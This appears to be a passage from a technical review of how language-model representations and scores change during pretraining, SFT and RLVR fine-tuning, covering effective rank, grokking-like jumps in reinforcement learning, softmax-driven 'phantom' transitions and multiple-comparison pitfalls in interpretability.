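The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers and with other samples of text. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, effective rank rose and fell again later, so the pattern can have more than three phases. "Phase" here means a long stretch of training and doesn't imply a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

To measure memorization, Li and colleagues compared each Pythia model with a simple lookup program. For every token, the program finds the longest preceding phrase that also occurs in the pretraining data and predicts what followed it there. Of these phrases, 89 per cent had five tokens or fewer. The rank correlation between the model's probabilities and the program's rose while effective rank was rising, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

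Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both of the later phases. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, most of the improvement came suddenly in the final phase. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA depends on using longer context, which the model learns to do in that phase. All-or-nothing scoring of the written answers could also explain the suddenness.

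These links are correlations between measurements that change during the same run. Across checkpoints of six models, the correlation between effective rank and SciQ accuracy ranged from −0.62 to −0.89. A shared trend over training could explain this, as it could for sharpness and benchmark scores. SciQ accuracy also improved while effective rank was rising, so higher accuracy doesn't always require a lower rank.

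Li and colleagues tested two parts of their account by intervention. The first test used a toy model, in which one linear layer produces features and a second assigns them to classes. It went through all three phases when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes. When the researchers removed either condition, effective rank rose and levelled off without later falling. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of the last layer.

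In the toy model, gradient descent first separates the common classes, then spreads the features out as the model's predictions for those classes become more confident. The model learns the rare classes last, when it has no spare dimensions left, so it has to represent them in directions it already uses, and the strongest direction grows most.

Li and colleagues also prove that each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its current size. Proportional growth alone doesn't explain the fall in effective rank. If singular values of 2 and 1 both grow by half, they become 3 and 1.5, and the effective rank stays the same. For it to fall, the stronger direction has to grow by a larger percentage, which happened in the simulation but doesn't follow from proportional growth. The proof also assumes linear features and inputs that don't interfere with one another, and neither assumption holds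 for a language model.

The second intervention removed directions from the last layer of trained models. The table shows accuracy on SciQ.

| Model | All directions | Without the ten strongest | Only the ten strongest | Only the fifty strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Guessing among four options gives 0.25, so the ten strongest directions were no use on their own, and the model didn't need them when it had the others. The weaker directions therefore matter for the task, but the result doesn't show that a change in effective rank improves or harms a model. Li and colleagues cite it in favour of measures that use the whole spectrum. But it also raises a doubt about RankMe, because the version based on variances gives most weight to the strongest directions.

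### Wider after SFT, narrower after RLVR

Li and colleagues tracked Tülu-3.1-8B through three successive stages of fine-tuning. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT, continued to rise during DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. The decay exponent moved in the opposite direction, as expected. Li and colleagues call SFT and DPO entropy-seeking and RLVR compression-seeking, by analogy with the phases of pretraining.

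This evidence comes from one model and one sequence of stages. The stages differed in data and learning rate as well as training objective, and RLVR came last. To test whether the objective is responsible, a researcher could start SFT and RLVR from the same checkpoint, use the same problems and compare effective rank after updates of equal size.

For SFT, Li and colleagues suspect that the extra directions store specific training examples, at the expense of generalization. To test this, they fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on Anthropic-HH, the set of assistant dialogues that Rofin and colleagues also used. With more pretraining, the loss fell on new examples from Anthropic-HH but not on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions. The Anthropic-HH models' win rate against versions fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm itself fell from 14 to 9 per cent as pretraining continued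 and the effective rank of the starting checkpoint rose.

The experiment varied the length of pretraining, so it can't isolate effective rank. Later checkpoints may also be sharper, which is how Rofin and colleagues explain the same kind of damage. And the experiment compares the effective rank of models before SFT, whereas the hypothesis is about the increase during SFT.

For RLVR, the proposed link is with exploration, meaning how varied a model's attempts at a problem are. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model generates $N$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate is

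$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

averaged over problems. Li and colleagues used 512 answers per problem from AMC-23, a mathematics competition. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better than its starting point at pass@16 but worse at pass@256.

Suppose the starting model solves each problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, and RLVR produces a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The starting model's pass@16 is about 15 per cent and its pass@256 is about 92 per cent. The trained model scores 50 per cent on both, so it is much more reliable on a single attempt, but extra attempts no longer help.

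A narrower representation might cause such a loss of variety, but the experiment shows only that the two happened during the same stage. RLVR raises the probability of answers that already succeed, which could reduce both variety and effective rank without either causing the other. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. A more direct test would hold effective rank steady during RLVR, for example by penalizing changes in the variances, and then measure pass@256.

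### When effective rank doesn't predict performance

Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether effective rank predicts how well models perform. They pretrained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embedding layers, and varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of data. They then fine-tuned the models on Python code or mathematical web pages and measured the loss on the new data and, to check for forgetting, on the pretraining data.

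The table shows rank correlations between effective rank and each loss, before and after a linear adjustment for model size and the number of pretraining tokens. A negative value means models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss.

| Loss | Unembedding matrix | Adjusted | Activations | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, before fine-tuning | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.77 | −0.01 |
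| Code, after fine-tuning on it | −0.63 | 0.04 | 0.91 | −0.14 |
| Mathematics, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | 0.01 | 0.91 | −0.11 |
| Pretraining data, after fine-tuning on code | −0.59 | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.04 |
| Pretraining data, after fine-tuning on mathematics | −0.63 | −0.03 | 0.88 | −0.01 |

Nearly all of the large unadjusted correlations disappear after adjustment for size and data. They also have opposite signs for the two matrices, so a higher effective rank can't be better for both. For activations, a higher effective rank still went with a somewhat lower loss in fine-tuning on mathematics after adjustment for all the training settings (−0.31). Kulkarni and colleagues found no measure that worked reliably across tasks.

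Training settings had clearer effects. Larger batches raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, but the loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that common tokens dominate the gradient in small batches and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions. Stronger weight decay also raised effective rank, but the smallest models performed best with weak decay.

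Kulkarni and colleagues also questioned whether low effective rank makes small models deteriorate late in pretraining. In Pythia-14M, the loss rises near the end of training just as the effective rank of the unembedding matrix drops. They trained a model with the same configuration except for the arrangement of its attention layers, and the loss didn't rise, nor did the effective rank drop. When they used less data and a small batch, effective rank fell far below its earlier level, but the loss still didn't rise. A low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause the deterioration, although a sudden drop might still be a warning sign.

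Effective rank was more useful for predicting fragility. Some of the smallest models had a good loss despite a very low effective rank, but they deteriorated badly when the researchers rounded their weights to lower precision. The relationship was less consistent in larger models.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Li and colleagues report that effective rank changes in step with what a model learns, while Kulkarni and colleagues report that it barely predicts performance. The two findings concern different matrices, which is the main reason they don't flatly contradict each other. The activation matrix has one row for each input, and the unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Their effective ranks can move in opposite directions without any change in the model's outputs.

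Two models that compute the same function can have very different effective ranks, just as they can differ in sharpness. Suppose the final activations have variances of 100 and 1 in two directions, and the unembedding matrix has a singular value of 1 in each. Dividing the first activation by 10 and multiplying the matching column of the unembedding matrix by 10 leaves every logit the same. But the effective rank of the activations, based on variances, rises from 1.06 to 2, and the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, based on singular values, falls from 2 to 1.36.

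The choice of matrix can be only part of the explanation, because Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the last layer's activations at the final token, as Li and colleagues did. But Kulkarni and colleagues compared finished models trained with different settings, while Li and colleagues followed each model through training. If effective rank rises and falls in every run, it can track the stage of training well without showing which finished model is better. The models in the two studies also differ greatly in size, and nobody has repeated the controlled comparison on models with billions of parameters.

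Kulkarni and colleagues mistakenly say that Li and colleagues linked low effective rank to memorizing phrases and high effective rank to longer-range learning, when the earlier work reported the reverse.

### Outliers, noise and replaced directions

A single strong direction can largely determine effective rank. Ten directions with variance 1 have an effective rank of 10. Adding an eleventh with variance 100 lowers it to 1.7 if the formula uses variances, even though the original ten are unchanged. If the eleventh direction's variance then grows to 1,000, effective rank falls to 1.08. Language models often have a few dimensions with unusually large activations, which some researchers call rogue dimensions. A fall in effective rank during fine-tuning could therefore mean that one such dimension grew while the others stayed the same. This is less likely in the RLVR results because the decay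 exponent also rose, and that exponent describes the decline across many directions.

Noise raises effective rank. If a layer has ten useful directions with variance 1, and training adds random activity with variance 0.1 in a hundred others, its effective rank rises from 10 to 63. Some of the directions added during SFT could in principle be ones that no later computation uses.

Effective rank also doesn't depend on which directions a layer uses, so replacing ten of eleven directions with equally strong new ones, as in the CKA example, leaves it unchanged.

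The number of inputs also limits the measured rank. With 1,000 inputs, centred activations can't have a rank above 999, even in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Li and colleagues say their measures need about 10,000 samples. A researcher who uses fewer should at least keep the number and choice of inputs the same at every checkpoint. Recalculating effective rank without the few strongest directions, and with both singular values and variances, would show whether a reported change involves most of the layer or only a few dimensions.

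## Does fine-tuning show sharp transitions?

In reinforcement learning, a model can fail almost every problem for hundreds of steps and then quickly learn to solve nearly all of them. These runs are the best evidence that fine-tuning can produce sharp transitions. They are weaker evidence of a sudden change inside the model, because each success gives the model more to learn from, so gradual learning can accelerate on its own. In supervised fine-tuning, representations change fastest at the start of a run, which can be explained without a transition.

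### A long plateau, then a rapid rise

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it never solved before training. They turned Manufactoria, a puzzle game from 2010, into a new programming language, so that no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. Programs in this language sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

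A checker ran each program on a set of tests. When the model received a reward only for passing all of them, it never began to learn. When it got partial credit for each test it passed, its reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with a full-pass rate (the share of programs that pass every test) below 0.01 per cent. Sun and colleagues then started with partial credit and switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

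The same pattern appeared in three other settings. Two used the same model, one on a different family of Manufactoria puzzles and the other on programs that simulate bouncing balls. The third used Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another developer, on the original puzzles. In the bouncing-ball run, the full-pass rate stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70 per cent around step 200. These changes are far too large to be noise. The learning rate was constant, so its schedule can't explain them either.

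It is less clear how much the timing depends on chance. The published configuration lists a single training seed, and the averages over four runs come from repeated evaluations rather than repeated training. The same pattern appears in four settings, which partly makes up for this but doesn't show how much the plateau's length would vary between training runs in the same setting.

A plateau also doesn't guarantee a later jump. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit rose only modestly and the full-pass rate stayed at zero. In another experiment, the model practised on easier puzzles before moving to the original ones. Practice on pattern matching led to near-complete mastery of the original puzzles, but practice on comparing numbers, which was about equally difficult, did not.

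Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but in grokking as originally described, only the test score jumps. Here the training score stays flat and then jumps, so the model had not memorized the training answers before the jump.

### Why success feeds on itself

These experiments used GRPO, which learns nothing from a problem if all the answers to it fail. Each step had 48 problems with 16 answers each. The table shows how many of the 48 problems would be informative at various success rates if all were equally hard.

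| Answers that succeed | Problems with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 10% | 39 |
| 50% | 48 |

At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, the model gets one informative problem about every 13 steps, while at 10 per cent it gets 39 per step. Learning therefore accelerates as the model improves, even though the algorithm and its settings stay the same.

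A model with a single logit shows how sharp the result can be. Let $s$ be the probability of success and let training raise its logit by following the gradient of the expected reward. That gradient is $s(1-s)$, and $s$ responds to its logit by the same factor, so

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta\, s^2(1-s)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Starting from 0.1 per cent and ending at 90 per cent, the model spends 88 per cent of the time getting to 1 per cent, and another 9 per cent getting to 10 per cent. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes less than 3 per cent of the time. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, but with groups of 16 answers the last stretch still takes only about 4 per cent. The equation is smooth and has no threshold, and the model never switches to a different way of solving the problem.

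The plateau could hide a great deal of progress. An increase from 0.01 to 0.9 per cent is ninetyfold, but it looks flat on an axis from 0 to 100. Plotting the full-pass rate on a logarithmic scale would help show whether it grew throughout the plateau or only just before the jump.

Sun and colleagues also increased the supply of successes directly, by saving the model's successful answers and showing them to it again when the same puzzle came up. This made the jump happen earlier, as the explanation predicts. The rise afterwards was slower, perhaps because the saved answers came from older versions of the model.

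All-or-nothing scoring makes the curve even steeper, as exact match did for ten-token answers. In that example the scoring rule affected only how researchers saw the model, but here the score is also the reward, so it affects how fast the model learns. Replotting the run with a continuous metric would not remove that effect. Measuring the share of tests passed throughout the jump would still show whether the programs were improving gradually.

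### When a plateau should appear

In practice, developers train on problems of many difficulties at once. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved that the gaps between difficulties can determine whether learning is smooth or sudden. They analysed a transformer with one attention layer that can already carry out each step of a calculation but has to learn which step comes next. It is rewarded only if the final answer is right.

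For a problem with $L$ steps, they show that, under certain conditions,

$$\text{reward} \approx \Delta^L, \qquad \text{learning signal} \propto \Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is roughly the probability of taking the right step (strictly, that probability minus the probability of an unrelated step). The signal is tiny when long calculations almost never succeed, and it shrinks again when there is little left to learn. The table shows the signal's relative size, assuming for simplicity that $\Delta$ is the same for every length.

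| $\Delta$ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.00002 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.80 | 0.066 | 0.007 | 0.000003 |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

If the training data contain only 5-step and 50-step problems, the 50-step problems contribute almost nothing until the model gets nearly every step right. By then, the signal from the 5-step problems is fading. Problems with 15 steps fill the gap, because their signal is strong before the 5-step signal has faded.

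Huang and colleagues prove this for mixtures in which each problem length is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the multiple is large, the model masters one length, then plateaus for a long time before its reward on the next length reaches 1 per cent. The reward then rises quickly to 99 per cent. If the multiple is moderate, the plateau is much shorter. During a plateau, training on the short problems keeps improving the attention layer, although the reward on them is already close to its maximum. The sudden rise in reward therefore follows steady internal progress, as in grokking.

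They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base to multiply whole numbers, measuring difficulty by the number of digits. When the lengths in the training data were close together, accuracy rose on one length after another. When the gaps were large, accuracy on the next length stayed near zero for a long time, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps.

The comparison is cleaner for the smaller model because its two mixtures had the same easiest and hardest problems. One mixture included every length from three to nine digits, and the other included only three, six and nine. The second contained more than twice as many problems of each length it included, so a shortage of practice on those lengths can't explain the delay. For the larger model, the mixture with large gaps also contained much harder problems, with up to 18 digits.

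The experiment supports the predicted plateaus better than the predicted jumps. If the score for a length stayed at zero until training ended, it might have jumped later or might never have jumped. The researchers tested only every 25 steps, on 200 problems per length, and gave credit only for an exactly correct product. A model that solves 1 per cent of problems would score zero on such a test about 13 per cent of the time.

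The theory covers a much simpler system than a language model. It holds as the number of possible states becomes very large, and it assumes that wrong sequences of steps almost never lead to the right answer. Hard problems may also require knowledge that easy ones don't, and the theory doesn't cover that case.

### Prompts that go from unsolved to solved

A jump on a single problem is harder to establish than a jump in an average score. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 1,024 mathematics problems and looked for those that went from unsolved to solved. They counted a problem as solved at a checkpoint if at least one of 64 sampled answers was correct. They continued training twice from one early checkpoint, changing only the random sampling of answers.

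In the first continuation, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved, and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the second, the averages were 118 and 103. These similar numbers suggest that many of the changes were sampling noise. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of answering a problem correctly on each attempt, all 64 attempts will fail 53 per cent of the time. Even if the model did not change between two tests, the problem would go from unsolved to solved 25 per cent of the time, and from solved to unsolved equally often.

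Zhu and colleagues call the first continuation the good one because it had more new solutions. Its net gain on the training problems was only 4, compared with 15 for the second, but it had the higher net gain on all three sets of validation problems, by one to four problems each.

They also looked for a sign that an unsolved problem was close to being solved. For each failed answer, they divided the model's uncertainty about the next token in the first fifth of the answer by its average over the whole answer. This ratio tended to be higher for problems that the model later solved. The signal could be useful, but it doesn't necessarily precede a sudden change. Some of the unsolved problems may already have had a success rate of 1 per cent, and the model's answers to them may have been more varied at the start for that reason.

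Their training method is more direct evidence about why hard problems stall. When all the answers to a problem fail, it penalizes the ones with high early uncertainty most, so the problem still contributes to the update. In the first 50 steps, the method solved more validation problems than ordinary GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it solved 80 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 70 per cent for GRPO. That difference is only three of the 30 problems, and results with a Llama model were mixed. Giving every failed answer the same small penalty did worse, so the lack of a gradient is probably only part of why hard problems stall.

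### Fast early change in supervised fine-tuning

SFT gives the model more feedback, because it provides a correct next token at every position. The gradient is often largest at the start, when the model's predictions are furthest from the example answers. Rofin and colleagues found a matching pattern in OLMo 1, where the angle between the main directions of the original and fine-tuned activations grew rapidly in the first steps and more slowly afterwards. The angle became larger early on in runs with higher learning rates and stayed larger than in the other runs, though fine-tuning loss was similar.

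Many ordinary processes are fast at first and slow later. If a quantity covers 5 per cent of the remaining distance to its final value at every step, it gets 90 per cent of the way there in 45 steps. In a 1,000-step run, that is 4.5 per cent of the steps, which counts as a sharp transition if the test is whether most of the change happens in a small fraction of the run. In a 100-step run, the same change would take almost half the steps. A random walk also moves away from its start faster early on, and after 10 per cent of its steps it has typically covered 32 per cent of its final distance.

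The early drift therefore looks like fast adjustment, with no sign of a separate event in the middle of the run. Forgetting may happen at the same time, since the runs whose representations drifted most also forgot most. This is less certain, because Rofin and colleagues' main comparison plots general ability against fine-tuning loss, not time. The early drift still matters to developers, because a first checkpoint at step 1,000 could miss most of it.

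Unwanted behaviours could also appear in a regular order without any transition. Suppose fine-tuning on bad advice steadily strengthens one tendency, and the model begins to make up facts when the strength reaches 1 and to give malicious answers when it reaches 2. Tests at successive checkpoints would find made-up facts first and malicious answers later in every run, although the model changed at a constant rate. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, steady improvement in one attention layer likewise makes the model master short problems before long ones. If the order of behaviours held across models and datasets, it would be a useful warning, whether or not each behaviour appeared suddenly.

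### Jumps between near-synonyms

The most detailed measurements of jumps in next-token training come from very small experiments. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) fine-tuned models on ten sentence openings, each with one correct next word and a competing near-synonym. In one example, about a general who ordered a retreat and would spend his life consumed by an emotion, the correct word was "shame" and the competitor was "guilt". The main experiments used five models with 70 to 410 million parameters.

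They measured progress using embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens in the model. Their order parameter is

$$\Phi = \sum_i p_i\left(G_{ig}^2 - G_{ic}^2\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and $G_{ig}$ and $G_{ic}$ are the cosine similarities of its embedding to those of the correct word $g$ and the competitor $c$. The formula comes from quantum mechanics, but the calculation is an ordinary weighted sum. If $G$ is the similarity between the two words, the correct word contributes its probability times $1-G^2$, and the competitor subtracts its probability times the same factor. For "longing" and "yearning", $G$ is 0.85 and the factor is only 0.28. All other likely tokens count for whichever of the two words they resemble more.

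Prakash and Dontabhaktuni calculated $\Phi$ after each of 50 steps. For each sentence, they divided the largest change in a single step by the average change per step. A ratio of 50 would mean that all the movement happened in one step, so dividing it by 50 gives the largest step's share of the movement. The table shows this share for four of the sentences in SmolLM-360M.

| Correct word | Similarity to competitor | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
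|---|---|---|---|
| longing | 0.85 | 67% | 8% |
| skepticism | 0.65 | 37% | 6% |
| shame | 0.61 | 15% | 6% |
| purpose | 0.30 | 9% | 7% |

With full fine-tuning, the jump for "longing" is extremely sharp, with two-thirds of the movement occurring in 2 per cent of the run. But Prakash and Dontabhaktuni count any ratio above 5 as a sharp jump, which requires only 10 per cent of the movement in one step. By this standard, nine of the ten sentences jumped with full fine-tuning and none with LoRA. In GPT-2-medium, all ten jumped with full fine-tuning and none with LoRA. In Llama-3.2-1B, which they added for this comparison, all ten jumped with both methods.

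Jumps also appeared with LoRA in Pythia-70M, in four of the eight sentences Prakash and Dontabhaktuni list. LoRA left the embeddings frozen in all these models, so every $G$ stayed the same. They conclude that the jumps can't be phase transitions in the geometry of the embeddings. They call the transitions phantoms and attribute them to the softmax function.

### How softmax sharpens a gradual change

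Softmax can turn steady growth in a logit into a curve with a long flat start and a steep middle. With two candidate tokens, the probability of the correct one is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\zeta}}$$

where $\zeta$ is the logit gap, the correct token's logit minus its competitor's. Suppose the gap grows by 1 at each step, from −8 to 8. The probability is still below 2 per cent after four steps, rises from 5 to 95 per cent over the next six or so, and then hardly changes. The same growth at 0.1 per step would take about 59 steps to cover the steep part.

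The probability curve therefore looks more abrupt when the logits move further at each step. In SmolLM-360M, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni found that the probability of "purpose" rose gradually at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ but jumped at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for the same sentence. They propose that a sentence shows a jump when the learning rate times $G$ exceeds a threshold, which they locate using these two results.

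The learning rate also complicates the comparison with LoRA. They used the same rate for both methods in SmolLM-360M, but they estimate that LoRA needs a rate about 35 times higher there before the correct word overtakes its competitor. With LoRA, the earliest switch came at step 30, and two sentences never switched. Frozen embeddings and much slower learning could each explain why the jumps disappeared. The Pythia runs used a rate five times higher than the SmolLM comparison, which fits the second explanation.

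### What the phantom study rules out

The jumps occur with LoRA even though the embeddings are frozen, so they don't require the embeddings to change. But this doesn't show that everything before the softmax changes smoothly, because LoRA still changes the attention weights and therefore the final hidden state, the vector of activations in the last layer. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, a token's logit is the dot product of its embedding and this hidden state. If the hidden state suddenly changed direction, the logits would jump even with the embeddings frozen.

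Prakash and Dontabhaktuni provide more relevant evidence by tracking how closely the hidden state aligns with the embeddings of the two words. In SmolLM-360M with full fine-tuning, both alignments changed smoothly through the jump. But these alignments capture only a small part of the hidden state. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni also scaled every embedding to length 1, whereas the model's actual logits depend on the lengths too.

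Their main example has a more serious problem. They report that the probability of "longing" rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 in a single step, while its logit gap over "yearning" grew by only 0.009. Softmax can't produce such a large rise from that change, which increases the odds of "longing" over "yearning" by less than 1 per cent. Going from 0.5 to 0.95 requires the odds of "longing" against all other tokens combined to rise 19-fold, equivalent to raising its logit by about 2.9 with the others held fixed.

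Something else must have changed. The real logits may have moved much more than the rescaled ones, or the probability that "longing" gained may have come from words other than "yearning". If the reported gap is right, "yearning" had less than 3 per cent of the probability even before the jump, so it wasn't the main alternative to "longing".

The reported values of $\Phi$ don't fit the formula either. With a similarity of 0.85, the correct word contributes at most 0.27 when its probability is 0.95, and the remaining 5 per cent of probability can add less than 0.03. Yet Prakash and Dontabhaktuni report that $\Phi$ reached 0.95. They also give the jump as 0.686, but a rise from their starting value of −0.1 to 0.95 would be 1.05. The general point about softmax is sound, but this example can't support it until someone rechecks the numbers.

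The order parameter $\Phi$ can also move in the wrong direction. In Pythia-70M, $\Phi$ fell even though the logit gap between "terror" and "fear" grew by 5.99, which would multiply the odds of "terror" over "fear" by about 400. This is probably because related words such as "terrorism" also became more probable and their embeddings count in favour of "fear", though Prakash and Dontabhaktuni did not measure this directly. They call the result a structural failure, although the model had become better at choosing between the two words.

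The choice of tokens used to calculate $\Phi$ can also create a jump. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni include only the most probable tokens, which together hold 95 per cent of the probability, and this set changes as the model learns. With LoRA, the curve for the sentence ending in "shock" seemed to jump, but it was smooth when they kept the set fixed. Repeating every full fine-tuning measurement with a fixed set would show whether any of the jumps in those measurements have the same cause.

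The Llama result remains unexplained. The researchers first suspected that Llama used separate output embeddings that LoRA had left free to move, but they checked and ruled this out. They suggest that its attention design or the similarities between its embeddings might be responsible, but haven't tested either idea. Llama may also learn faster with LoRA at the chosen learning rate, and measuring its real logits at each step would be a good way to test this.

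The data are also very narrow. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni trained the models on the same ten sentences they measured, one per step and always in the same order. They acknowledge that they did not test other orders, and they report no repeated seeds. A step on one sentence about guilt or grief could easily affect the next, so the order might determine when some of the jumps occur.

Their best-sounding result is that they predicted the LoRA learning-rate threshold of a sixth model, gpt-neo-125m, to within 2.1 per cent before measuring it. The prediction is $G$ times the intended learning rate, divided by 1.70, an average over three other models whose values ranged from 0.90 to 2.83. Dividing by those individual values instead would have given predictions from 41 per cent too low to 85 per cent too high. Doubling the intended learning rate would also double the prediction without changing the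 model. The close match was therefore probably luck.

### Internal measures during a jump

No published study appears to have measured curvature, CKA and effective rank at closely spaced steps while a model's behaviour jumped during fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from separate studies and is mostly negative or too coarse. Critical sharpness didn't change abruptly when OLMo-2's mathematics score jumped during mid-training. Li and colleagues found that effective rank fell steadily during the RLVR stage they tracked, but they weren't studying a sudden gain. Rofin and colleagues tried CKA during fine-tuning and found it too noisy to be informative, so they used angles instead.

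The Manufactoria run would be a good one to study because its jump is large and its learning rate is constant. A researcher could save the model at every step from shortly before the jump until shortly after it, then record the probability of successful programs and the three internal measures for each saved model. Repeating the run with ten or more seeds would show whether the internal changes come at the same point relative to the jump each time.

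Even if curvature, CKA and effective rank all changed quickly together, the cause might just be that the weights were moving further per step. GRPO has little to learn from during the plateau and much more during the rise, so the weights may also move much faster during the rise. Plotting the measures against the number of informative problems seen so far, instead of the number of steps, would help to distinguish this effect from a reorganization. A change that looked gradual on the new axis would reflect the supply of feedback, while one that stayed abrupt would be better evidence of a reorganization.

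### Which senses of transition the evidence supports

The studies that report jumps measured them in different ways.

| Study | What jumped | How often measured | Continuous metric? | Training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Share of programs passing every test | During training, 768 answers per step | No | One listed |
| Huang and colleagues | Exact multiplication accuracy | Every 25 steps | No | Not stated |
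| Zhu and colleagues | Whether any of 64 answers was correct | At checkpoints in a run of a few steps | No | Three runs |
| Prakash and Dontabhaktuni | Order parameter based on embeddings | Every step | Yes | No repeats reported |

The evidence that scores can jump is strong. The full-pass rate rose from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent with two models and on more than one kind of task. Jumps on individual problems are much less certain, because a problem can seem to go from unsolved to solved even when the model hasn't changed.

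There is moderate evidence that a continuous quantity changes fast at the start of SFT, and weak evidence that one does so later in a run. Representations drift quickly early on, but the speed seems to reflect ordinary adjustment to new data. The order parameter in the phantom study is continuous and jumps in the middle of runs, but the study's best example is unreliable because its numbers are inconsistent. In reinforcement learning, nobody has yet shown whether the probability of success grew smoothly on a logarithmic scale before the jump.

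There is little evidence that ordinary fine-tuning runs split into two groups by random seed. Runs in the 80-seed Qwen experiment did split this way, but only after the researchers had replaced the model's last layers. Reinforcement learning seems a likely place to find a split, because the first successes are rare and partly a matter of luck, so some seeds might jump within a fixed budget and others might not. In the only relevant test here, Zhu and colleagues ran five short continuations from one checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On average, the continuations solved 14.9 per cent of the unsolved problems for the first time, with a standard error of 0.4 points, so they differed very little. They were probably too short to reveal a split that takes hundreds of steps to develop.

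Nobody has demonstrated a phase transition in the physicist's sense during fine-tuning. The theory of Huang and colleagues comes closest, because in their model the rise becomes shorter relative to the plateau as the number of possible states grows. But this is a mathematical result about a one-layer transformer, whose attention layer improves steadily throughout the plateau. Researchers could test for a phase transition in real language models by using the gap between difficulties as the control parameter and checking whether some internal quantity changes regime along with the reward.

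## From a changed statistic to a claim about what was learned

A jump in CKA, effective rank or curvature is weak evidence that a model learned something specific at that moment. The inference depends on five premises, and no published fine-tuning study appears to have tested all five for the same jump.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 32 layers on medical questions for 1,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 50 steps. Between steps 600 and 650, the effective rank of layer 20 falls by a fifth. At about the same time, the model starts giving dangerous advice. The developer concludes that it learned to do so at around step 600. The premises are:

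1. The fall in effective rank is real.
2. The optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the choice of inputs did not cause it.
3. It coincides with a change in behaviour.
4. It is specific to dangerous advice, so other training would not have produced it.
5. Whatever changed in layer 20 helps to cause the dangerous advice.

If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. If any were false, the conclusion might still be right, but the jump would then not be a good reason to believe it.

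### Finding a jump among 1,280 comparisons

The fall in layer 20 is weaker evidence if the developer found it by searching two statistics across 32 layers and 20 intervals between checkpoints, which is 1,280 comparisons. If nothing had changed, a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would still flag about 64 of them.

Looking only at the interval in which behaviour changed doesn't solve the problem, because that interval still has 64 comparisons, of which about three would be flagged by chance. If the comparisons were independent, there would be a 96 per cent chance of at least one false flag. A developer who searches for an internal change to match the change in behaviour will therefore almost always find one.

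*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows the problem in a network that had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some of the main directions in its layers correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. A standard correction divides this threshold by the number of comparisons, which would lower it to 0.004 per cent for the medical model.

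Neighbouring layers are not independent evidence, so the developer can't rule out chance just because effective rank fell in ten layers in a row. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activations it receives and passes on the sum, so a change in layer 11 also reaches every later layer. The layers also process the same inputs, so an unusual sample affects all of them. If measurements in all 32 layers correlate with one another at 0.9, their average is only about as precise as the average of 1.1 independent measurements.

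This dependence doesn't change the expected number of false flags, but it makes them cluster. Flags in ten neighbouring layers can look like a coherent event when they all come from the same chance fluctuation. Neighbouring intervals also share a checkpoint, so one bad measurement at step 650 would produce a fall before it and a rise after it.

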